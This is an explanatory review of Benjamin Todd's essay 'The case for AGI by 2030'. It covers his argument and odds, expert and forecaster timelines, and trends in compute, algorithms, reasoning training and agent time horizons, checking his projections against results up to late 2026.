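# Benjamin Todd's essay "The case for AGI by 2030": argument and evidence

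## The essay's argument and the expert opinion behind it

"The case for AGI by 2030" is an essay by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Todd argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats humans at most cognitive tasks, could plausibly arrive by about 2030, and that if it doesn't, progress will probably slow. He describes himself as a non-expert. He wrote the essay for newcomers, as the first chapter of a guide for people who want to help AGI's arrival go well.

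The essay first appeared on the website of the charity 80,000 Hours on 21 March 2025. Todd sent it to his newsletter readers on 6 April, posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum that month, and released a podcast reading in May. The forum version's opening question is whether AGI could come by 2028, while in the podcast, Todd's *The Case for AGI by 2030*, the year is 2030. Todd heavily revised the web version in October 2026. The new text, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, has different odds and much new evidence. Todd also removed the finding that an AI tool had made top materials scientists 80% faster, because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has since disowned the paper behind it.

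Todd has been writing about AGI since 2014. He recalls that its arrival within five years seemed very unlikely then. By 2025, he thought it was possible to see roughly how AGI might work and who might build it.

### From language model to agent

These systems start as language models, which are networks of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network. The network predicts missing pieces of the text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of repetitions, the developers have a base model, which holds a lot of knowledge but produces erratic text.

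Further training makes the model useful. In one method, people rate the model's answers, and training shifts it towards the kind they preferred. A newer method, which took off in 2024, uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics puzzles. The model works through a problem step by step, its final answer is checked, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 this way.

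Developers turn a reasoning model into an agent by giving it a memory and access to tools. The agent starts with a goal and a plan. It then acts, stores the results, and revises the plan, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal or the goal proves impossible.

### The argument in steps

Stripped of its examples, the case that Todd made in spring 2025 runs as follows.

1. Four things drive recent progress: larger base models, training models to reason, letting them work longer on each question, and building agents out of them.
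2. All four can continue until 2028, and perhaps until 2032.
3. If results on standard tests keep improving at the recent pace, then by 2028 there will be systems with better-than-human reasoning and expert knowledge of every field, able to finish projects of several weeks on their own.
4. Such systems could speed up AI research itself, and then robotics, the technology industry and science, whether or not anyone calls them AGI.
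5. The inputs to progress (chiefly computing power and researchers, and the money for both) cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030.
6. So either AI becomes capable enough by about 2030 to keep its own progress going, or progress slows.

The essay concludes that either AI could speed up AI research or progress will slow. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still think the slowdown far more likely, since the steps show only that AI could speed up research, not that it will. Todd's best argument for a slowdown is that AI may stay poor at messy tasks, which are ill-defined, depend on a lot of context and have no quick check of success. Research may be mostly that kind of work. The steps therefore don't establish how likely each outcome is, and Todd's odds are a separate judgement.

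### The odds, and what they are odds of

In 2025 Todd put the two branches at roughly 50:50, though he said his estimate could vary between 30% and 80% depending on the day. He thought it clearly overconfident to put the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10%. He also sketched a possible trend in which the probability of AGI arriving in any given year rises until around 2027, then falls to perhaps a tenth of its 2025 level by the mid-2030s.

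That range of 30% to 80% is wide partly because "AGI" covers several different achievements. Todd generally defines it as AI at or above human level at most cognitive tasks. But he most wants to forecast AI that can contribute meaningfully to AI research, because that could set off a feedback loop. A footnote in the forum version puts the threshold for this at roughly the point where a research team with AI help becomes more than twice as productive as one without, which would amount to doubling the research workforce.

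Todd's answer in spring 2025 to whether AGI would arrive by 2030 depended heavily on the definition. If AGI means reasoning better than almost all humans when given an hour, he thought it had basically arrived. If it means AI capable of doing research, he thought the odds were about even. If it means doing almost all remote work better and more cheaply than a person, he thought it would probably come after 2030 and might well take longer than research-capable AI, because of a long tail of obstacles to deployment.

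By late 2026 AI was closer to the research threshold, but it is hard to tell how close. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI tools have made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive. But programming is only part of research, and if it were half the work (Todd's illustrative figure for software engineers), doubling its speed would raise total output by a third.

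Todd now gives 40% to a fast scenario, in which AI with transformative effects arrives within the next few years, 30% to a medium one, in which it arrives later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He adds that these odds can move by 25 percentage points from day to day, and he sets aside the possibility of a major deliberate pause. The 40% is only loosely comparable with the 50:50 split of 2025, because the fast scenario now ends around 2029 and the revised essay defines AGI more strictly, as doing *almost all* cognitive tasks *better* than humans. The clearer change is that the early 2030s, which had no separate place in the 2025 split, now get nearly a third of the probability.

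### Five groups of forecasters

Todd wanted to defer to experts but concluded that he could not. He explained why in a companion article, *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (2025), which 80,000 Hours has since updated as *Shrinking AGI timelines*. He compares five groups by the year by which each gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving.

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance by | What counts as AGI |
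|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | No clear definition |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 | AI better than humans at all tasks |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 | Four-part test, including robotics |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | about 2047 | Same four-part test |
| Samotsvety forecasters | 2023 | about 2029 | Same four-part test |

The essay opens with forecasts from the leaders of AI companies. In November 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI said only that he expected progress to continue at its current rate; by January he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected powerful capabilities in two to three years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went from "as soon as 10 years" in the autumn to three to five years in January. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office, in an official document,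 to expect "powerful AI", at the level of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is sceptical of that forecast. Todd grants that the leaders are selected for optimism and have money to raise, but he gives their views some weight because they see the next generation of systems before anyone else does.

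The largest body of evidence comes from Katja Grace, who had run her survey of AI researchers four times by 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round. Grace also asked when all *occupations* would become fully automatable, and the 50% date for that was 2116.

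Those two medians are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is just a bundle of tasks. Respondents may have imagined that people would still want human priests, or, as 80,000 Hours suggests, they may not have thought very carefully. Either way, the answer depended so much on wording that it is hard to rely on either date. The researchers had also underestimated how soon AI would write simple Python code. In 2022 they expected it around 2027, and in 2023, when models could arguably do it already, they moved the date to 2025.

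In early 2025, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was 2031. In 2020, the median was about 50 years away. The site's test for AGI is awkward because it includes robotics, which an AI could fail even if it could transform research, but leaves out long projects and new scientific insight. An AI could therefore pass the test and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

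Superforecasters are people with exceptional records at predicting political and economic events. Those in the table took part in a four-month tournament in 2022 that brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. Thirty-three of the superforecasters supplied the AGI estimate. Samotsvety, a small team of especially successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave AGI a 28% chance by 2030. The two groups' estimates differ by about 18 years on the same definition of AGI. Some of the difference must be due to timing, since ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts, and some to the forecasters themselves, since people who choose to study AI closely tend to think it important.

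Todd concludes only that experts can neither rule AGI by 2030 in nor rule it out. He argues by analogy that if 30% of experts say a plane will explode and 70% say it will not, nobody should conclude that the plane is safe. The analogy gives a good reason to take precautions, but it does not help anyone decide whether the figure is 30% or 3%.

### What readers objected to

Commenters on the forum first criticized the expert evidence. One wrote that company leaders compete for investment and that nobody trusts tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco. Another recalled that nearly every year since 2015, Elon Musk had promised full self-driving within about a year. Todd replied that he had reported the leaders' forecasts to check them against other evidence, and that his argument did not depend on the forecasts. He said he would neither defer to the leaders nor ignore them, and he compared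 asking them about AGI to asking the car industry how fast cars will be in five years.

A sharper version of the complaint used the companies' own revenue projections. OpenAI was projecting about $100–120 billion for 2029, and Anthropic $34.5 billion for 2027. The commenter argued that these figures, though large, were smaller than Microsoft's revenue and hardly what a firm about to automate all thought would project. Todd answered that revenue lags behind capability and that investors would not have believed anything higher. The commenter then asked whether OpenAI was truthful when it predicted AGI soon and lying when it did not. Todd said he did not especially trust it on either front. Later events supported Todd's side better than his answer did. By September 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at around $65 billion a year, so its projection for 2027 was much too low.

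Others pointed to the late dates in the surveys. AI researchers had given 2116 for the automation of all jobs, and superforecasters had given 2081 as the year by which AGI was 50% likely. Todd replied that the superforecasters had answered before ChatGPT was released, knew little about AI, and had already been badly wrong about the growth of computing power. He said that the researchers had contradicted themselves, and that being good at AI research does not make someone good at forecasting its progress.

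One commenter asked why the essay then opened with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and accused Todd of playing expert opinion up when it agreed with him and down when it did not. This seems a fair criticism of the essay, which presents the leaders' views in its first paragraph but only links to the surveys. It is less fair to the companion review, where Todd criticizes both the leaders and the researchers for lacking forecasting expertise, and adds that the leaders have been too optimistic in the past.

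The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* rejected the whole conclusion. It cited puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, as well as AI blunders such as treating an event in 2025 as the cause of one in 2024, and it argued that progress is slow and incremental. Todd's own revised essay makes a point similar to the one about blunders, as it still calls AI unreliable. The argument about slow progress has become much less convincing since the post was written.

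### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

After the essay came out, many forecasters turned sceptical of early dates during 2025 and then swung back in early 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. By February 2026, the Metaculus dates had slipped by two years, to a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Eli Lifland, a leading member of Samotsvety who also works with the AI Futures Project, had a median date for AGI of 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 in January 2026, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*. By October 2026, 80,000 Hours said his group expected AI that can automate coding around 2027–2030 and AI better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later. By May 2026, the experts and superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute polls regularly had also raised their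 expectations of AI's impact, as the institute reported in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*.

The company leaders now make even bolder claims. Altman said in July 2026 that "we are, like, in the singularity now", and Hassabis said in June that AGI was only a few years away.

How far to trust each of these groups now depends partly on its track record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public most consistently underestimated the pace of progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem on the level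 of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

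Todd is judging his own record here, and "almost everyone" is a bit strong. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill. Predicting test scores accurately also doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction about AGI. Still, the usual reason for discounting early dates was that the people who gave them were prone to hype, and on this record the people who gave late dates made the larger errors.

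Experts still disagree, but less than they did. At the end of November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, whom Todd had called one of the best advocates of longer timelines. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. In spring 2025 he had expected to wait about 35 years for economic growth above 5% a year. Although that is a different milestone, the two figures strongly suggest that his timelines have shortened considerably.

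Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about the fourth step of Todd's argument, which concerns what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the stock of chips and real-world data stayed fixed. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of that research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to expect software improvements alone to keep speeding up further improvements for long, and puts the chance of such an explosion over the next three years at 10–20%.

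## Trends in computing power, algorithms and reasoning training

Todd bases his forecast on the inputs to AI models, mainly computing power (compute) and the algorithms that determine how much performance a given amount of compute yields.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

With more compute, developers can train a model with more parameters on more text. Its performance then improves in a regular way, which researchers call a scaling law. In the usual version, each tenfold rise in compute lowers the model's prediction error by a similar amount, until the error nears a floor. Steady improvement therefore needs compute to keep multiplying. At 4x a year, Todd's figure for leading models, a tenfold rise takes about 20 months.

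Scaling laws are only patterns in past data, but they have held over a very wide range. OpenAI trained an improved version of a coding model with 100,000 times more compute, and it solved steadily harder problems. Researchers had published papers on these laws by 2020, so Todd argues that GPT-4 did not surprise anyone who had followed that research.

Better algorithms make the same compute go further. Todd estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. A developer with four times the compute and three times the efficiency can do what would have taken 12 times the compute with the old methods. Over five years, that comes to

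4⁵ × 3⁵ = 1,024 × 243 ≈ 250,000.

Todd's own figure is 300,000. The difference is mostly rounding, since a tenfold gain every two years is 3.16x a year, which would bring the total to about 324,000. He expected someone to have trained a model that far beyond GPT-4 by around 2028, and called it "GPT-6" because he also put the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 300,000x. GPT-2 could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, while GPT-4 beat most high-school students at college entrance exams.

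The two jumps may not match so closely. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-4 in March 2023, about four years apart. Todd's table treats 2019–2023 as five years of growth, but four years at 12x a year gives only about 21,000x. Either effective compute grew faster than 12x a year in that period, or the earlier jump was smaller than the one he projects.

Todd cited Dario Amodei's projection that a GPT-6-sized model would cost $10 billion. In footnotes he also gave one estimate of $6 billion and another of two to three times Amodei's figure. He put the cost of GPT-4's final training run at $40 million. As a rough check, five years of growth from that figure would bring the cost to about $4 billion at the 2.5x a year he assumed for spending on the largest runs, or $21 billion at the 3.5x a year that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives for training costs. So $10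 billion is a reasonable middle figure. It is also affordable. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though not on a single training run.

### How the trends have held up

Training compute has grown slightly faster than the 4x a year Todd assumed. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen 5x a year since 2020 for leading language models, with a likely range of 4x to 6x. Using 5x instead of 4x raises the five-year total from about 250,000 to about 760,000.

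The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, roughly 25 times as many as GPT-4 by Todd's estimate. That almost exactly matches growth of 4x a year over the 28 months between the two releases. "GPT-6" would need 40 times as many calculations as Grok 4, which a developer would reach in early 2028 at the same pace. Newer models have probably already used more computation than Grok 4.

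There are also signs of slower growth. 80,000 Hours now says that pretraining has scaled up somewhat more slowly than before, because developers found better uses for their compute. The revised essay repeats the 300,000x projection, which needs 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, but elsewhere it describes clusters that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2028. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown only about 3.3x a year since 2022. Training compute can outgrow that total only by taking a larger share of it, which can't go on indefinitely.

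Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year. Amodei guessed about 4x. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues got about 3x by tracking the prices of open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Todd's figure of 3x is close to all three.

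*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher estimate. It tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score on an index of AI ability. This measures how quickly developers catch up with a level someone has already reached, which may be far easier than reaching a new one. Putting 60× into Todd's calculation would raise his figure of 250,000 to about 800 billion. The 60× estimate shouldn't be used that way, but the difference shows how much the answer depends on how "efficiency" is defined.

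The definition of effective compute assumes that a better algorithm gives the same gain at every scale, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, but the gains from many algorithms vary with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore be old ideas giving larger gains as compute grows, an argument set out in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

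This research supports an objection that James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, made in 2025 to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. The paper combines growth in training compute, in compute for running models and in algorithmic efficiency into a rise of 25x a year. Fodor objected that these trends aren't independent, because investment in compute will probably slow if algorithms stop improving. He added that most technologies improve very quickly at first and then slow down, and he cited GPT-4.5 as a sign that this might already be happening to AI. OpenAI was withdrawing that large and expensive model from its service for developers within months of release.

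One of the paper's authors replied, agreeing that nobody can simply assume the trends will continue and that GPT-4.5 had seemed disappointing. But the author argued that pretraining compute had already grown about 100-million-fold since the invention of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and that someone who knew only that history should not expect the trend to break at the next step. The author also suggested that progress comes from a series of overlapping S-curves, so a new source of gains can take over as an old one flattens.

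Events so far support the reply on persistence. Growth in pretraining did slow, but reasoning training took over and total training compute kept rising. Fodor seems right, however, that the two trends are not independent. Multiplying 4 by 3 works while both continue, but if compute growth falters, efficiency gains will probably shrink too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest algorithmic advances of the past had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Todd also accepts that the two trends are linked.

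### Teaching models to reason

By 2025, Todd thought progress no longer depended on ever-larger base models, because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could produce faster gains.

The method didn't seem to work before 2023, because the models made too many mistakes. If each step is right 80% of the time, a 20-step solution is correct only about once in 90 attempts, which leaves training with almost no correct solutions to reinforce.

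Once models could solve some of the problems, they could produce training data for later models. A developer can ask a model to attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, discard the wrong answers and train the next model on the rest. That model solves harder problems, and its solutions help train the one after. Todd argues that this isn't circular, because checking the answers separates good reasoning from bad. The data is also better than most text on the internet, since it contains every step of the reasoning.

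Checking the final answer can still miss a bad argument. In spring 2025, graders marked full proofs that several leading models had written for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and none of the models scored above 5%. When a commenter raised this, Todd replied that the graders hadn't tested o3 and that a newer Google model had reportedly scored about 20%. The objection is now much weaker. 80,000 Hours reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's best internal model solved more than 100 open mathematics problems.

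Todd's main evidence for the method comes from two tests. One, GPQA Diamond, consists of multiple-choice science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer but other people can't, even with 30 minutes on Google. GPT-4 did only slightly better than random guessing, which would score 25%. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to turn its GPT-4o model into o1, which scored about 70%, roughly the same as the PhDs. Three months later, o3 scored higher than the PhDs.

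The second test was FrontierMath, on which o3 scored 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The comparison slightly favors o3, because OpenAI ran o3's test itself, while Epoch AI tested the earlier models. OpenAI had also been somewhat involved in creating the benchmark. Todd still thought o3 was clearly better.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek replicated many of o1's results with its model R1, using close to the simplest possible version of the method. Users could see R1's whole chain of reasoning, which included testing several hypotheses and backtracking after mistakes. DeepSeek hadn't directly trained it to use these tactics. Todd took R1's success as a sign that a huge amount was left to try.

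Todd also thought there was a lot of room to spend more on reinforcement learning. He estimated that R1's had cost about $1 million and that the leading companies could afford $1 billion, a thousandfold increase. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that turning its base model into R1 had cost $294,000. (The base model itself had cost about $6 million.) Todd's estimate was therefore about three times too high, and spending could grow around 3,400-fold before reaching $1 billion.

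His projection for 2028 was bolder. He suggested that the effective compute for reinforcement learning could grow 40,000x, from these assumptions:

- Companies would spend 100 to 1,000 times more money on it.
- Chips would be four times as efficient.
- Algorithms would be 100 times as efficient.
- Models would be 10 to 100 times larger, and so would need more compute for each step.

Together these give a range of 400x to 40,000x. Todd's footnote gives an upper end of 400,000x, but that would follow only if models didn't get any larger. The 40,000x in his table is already the best case.

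Such rapid growth may also have been a one-time gain. Suppose reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget that grows 4x a year. If a developer raises that share to 50% within a year, the budget for reinforcement learning grows 200x. After that the share can at most double, so the reinforcement learning budget can't grow much faster than the whole budget. 80,000 Hours accepts this point. Reinforcement learning was a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and is now the majority, so it will grow in line with the total.

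Todd argues that a new driver of progress has appeared every year or two, and that researchers start looking for one when returns diminish. This is a good reason to expect another, but the next one may contribute less or come later.

So far there is no sign of a slowdown in the results. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. The top score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. A slowdown could still come, since slower growth in reinforcement learning may take time to affect the results.

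### Paying for longer thought

A developer can also use more compute while a model answers a question, called test-time compute. Todd estimated that GPT-4o could usefully think for the equivalent of about a minute of human time, and o1 and R1 for about an hour, based on how much text a person could produce in that time. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it thought for up to 100 times longer than normal. Another technique is to have a model attempt a problem hundreds of times and choose the most common answer.

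This led Todd to predict that people in 2026 could pay 100,000 times more to get performance that would otherwise arrive in 2028. Suppose a model in 2028 can answer a question for $1. A model from 2026 might reach the same answer by thinking 100,000 times longer, at a cost of $100,000. Most users wouldn't pay that, but a company might pay it to solve a crucial engineering problem.

The prediction relies on a 2023 Epoch AI estimate of how much training compute the extra thinking can replace. Todd put this at 1,000 times more training compute, but the passage he quoted gives 100 times, and only in some cases. The lower figure is nearly enough for his purpose, since two years of growth at 12x a year comes to 144x.

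Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13x a year across five benchmarks. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 within 18 months. At 13x a year, performance that costs $1 in 2028 would cost about $170 in 2026, far less than Todd's figure of $100,000. However, their data covers only scores that some model had already reached, whereas Todd was mainly thinking of abilities that nobody could otherwise get in 2026.

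Falling prices are also a poor measure of how fast algorithms improve. Gains of about 3x a year from algorithms and 1.5x from cheaper chips would together explain a fall of 4.5x, not 13x. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition drives the price down. One reader pointed out that AI companies were also making large losses, so investors were subsidizing prices. The rate also varies a lot between tests. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5x a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2x on another.

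The most striking use of test-time compute so far was to solve a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. OpenAI said its models produced more than 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, to do so. 80,000 Hours equates this to about 1,000 years of human thought. It assumes a rate of 300 tokens a minute, at which a person would need about 630 years without a break, or 1,900 years of eight-hour days.

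### The projections for the end of 2026

In spring 2025, Todd extrapolated the scores on several benchmarks to the end of 2026. The table lists four that test how well a model answers questions.

| Benchmark | End of 2024 | Todd's projection for end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (high-school competitions) | 100% | 100% | Already at the maximum |
| GPQA Diamond | about 90% | Saturated | 93.8% by November 2025 |
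| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% | 40% to saturated | 41% by November 2025 |
| FrontierMath | 25% | 50% to saturated | 94% by September 2026 |

The two results from November 2025 are Google's figures for its Gemini 3 Deep Think model. Todd's first two projections were close to certain when he made them, because the scores could hardly rise further. The other two were less certain, and both came true early. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 3,000 questions at the limits of human knowledge, reached the bottom of his projected range a year early.

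On FrontierMath, Todd's simple extrapolation was much more accurate than the 32% he forecast later, in August 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had saturated even Tier 4, a harder set of FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI has since turned to a collection of 50 unsolved research problems, of which AI had solved six by September, according to 80,000 Hours.

These results make it hard to argue that more compute has stopped producing better models, but they don't show how useful the models will be. Fodor argued that a benchmark is good evidence of ability only if models that score well on it also do well on other tasks, and that few researchers had checked this. He also warned that models may have seen the questions in their training data, or may rely on shortcuts instead of real reasoning. The co-author agreed that high scores don't necessarily lead to useful work, and called this one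 of the main disagreements about AI's effects.

The solutions to open problems deal with one of Fodor's worries, since a model can't have memorized an answer that nobody had found. They provide less evidence about whether the skill carries over to other fields, because mathematics has checkable answers and so is where reinforcement learning should work best.

There is some evidence of progress elsewhere. Todd noted that o1 had improved at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training in it. According to 80,000 Hours, *The New York Times* found in March 2026 that most people preferred AI writing to that of famous authors such as Ursula K. Le Guin. But this preference doesn't show that a model can run a long project. Scaling laws predict a model's error from its compute, but no known law predicts how much of a researcher's job it can do.

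## Tests of how long a task AI agents can finish

A researcher's job consists largely of long chains of actions, which exam questions don't test. Todd considered better agents the most uncertain of the four drivers of progress, but he thought they could improve suddenly, because errors compound over a series of actions as they do in a chain of reasoning. Even booking a hotel takes tens of steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), compared with about 82% if it gets each step right 99% of the time.

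By the same calculation, an agent can finish a chain of six or seven steps half the time at 90% reliability, 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the chain about ten times longer, so steady gains in reliability could make feasible tasks exponentially longer. This assumes that one mistake ruins the whole task. Real agents can sometimes notice and correct mistakes, so they may not need to be quite so reliable.

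METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, saw the same weakness in practice. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

### Two early tests

Todd's first evidence that agents had begun to work came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub that typically take a person about an hour. With a simple set of tools, GPT-4 solved about 20% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 50%. OpenAI's o3 reportedly solved over 70%, which Todd took to mean it was basically as good as a professional engineer at self-contained tasks.

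He expected models to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2026. A reader commenting in the thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best score at about 75% in the summer of 2025. That was progress, but it was below the 85% that *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, had projected for that summer.

Even a perfect score would be weaker evidence than Todd assumed. METR later found that human maintainers rejected about half of the AI solutions that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, because the code worked but was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions (*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, 2026).

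Todd called METR's RE-Bench perhaps the most important benchmark in the world, because its problems closely resemble the engineering work of improving AI systems. The tasks include fine-tuning a model and predicting the result of an experiment. METR gave agents and human experts equal time. A simple agent built on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the experts over two hours, but the experts overtook it at around four, because they gained more from extra time. The agent's early lead may have come partly from working faster.

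### How METR computes a time horizon

RE-Bench is now part of a larger set of tasks that METR uses to try to measure all agents on one scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model succeeds at in half of its attempts.

METR first times professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity on each task. They have about five years of experience on average. People usually make about four attempts at a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from the successful attempts. Agents then get the same instructions and try each task six times, and a program scores the results.

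For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *α* reflects how capable the model is, and *β* reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is the time *t* at which log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*.

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo. Those two points imply that *β* is about 0.56, so doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 43%. GPT-5 would have about a 36% chance of finishing a task of four and a half hours.

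METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the name "time horizon" can be misleading. It refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each project. Someone who already knew the code could often finish sooner, so a "two-hour task" may take an experienced employee less than two hours.

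### Todd's projections and the results

When Todd wrote, METR had found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and perhaps every four months from 2024. Todd started from a horizon of 30 minutes at the end of 2024. Over the next 24 months, the two rates give:

- 30 minutes × 2^(24/7) ≈ 5.4 hours
- 30 minutes × 2^(24/4) = 32 hours

Todd rounded the first figure to six hours. In the podcast, he said the faster trend would give almost twice as much, or "roughly one day long tasks", but it would actually give about six times as much, or four eight-hour working days.

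He also projected that agents would be able to do tasks several weeks long by the end of 2028. If task length starts at one hour in early 2025 and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 95 hours 46 months later. That is a little over two 40-hour weeks, so "several" is a slight overstatement.

The table shows some of METR's estimates over time. They come from different versions of its tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

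| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | by September 2026 | about a work week |

Agents passed Todd's six hours about ten months early. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, was also too cautious. In January 2026 she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

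The last row comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. This fits Todd's starting point well. Going from 30 minutes to 40 hours takes 6.3 doublings, or 23 months at that rate, which is the time from the end of 2024 to METR's update. Todd's figure of six hours was therefore about seven times too low, but the four-month trend, calculated correctly, came close.

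After METR's January 2026 update, the forum post *METR time horizons* predicted that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. There was no sign of a slowdown by November.

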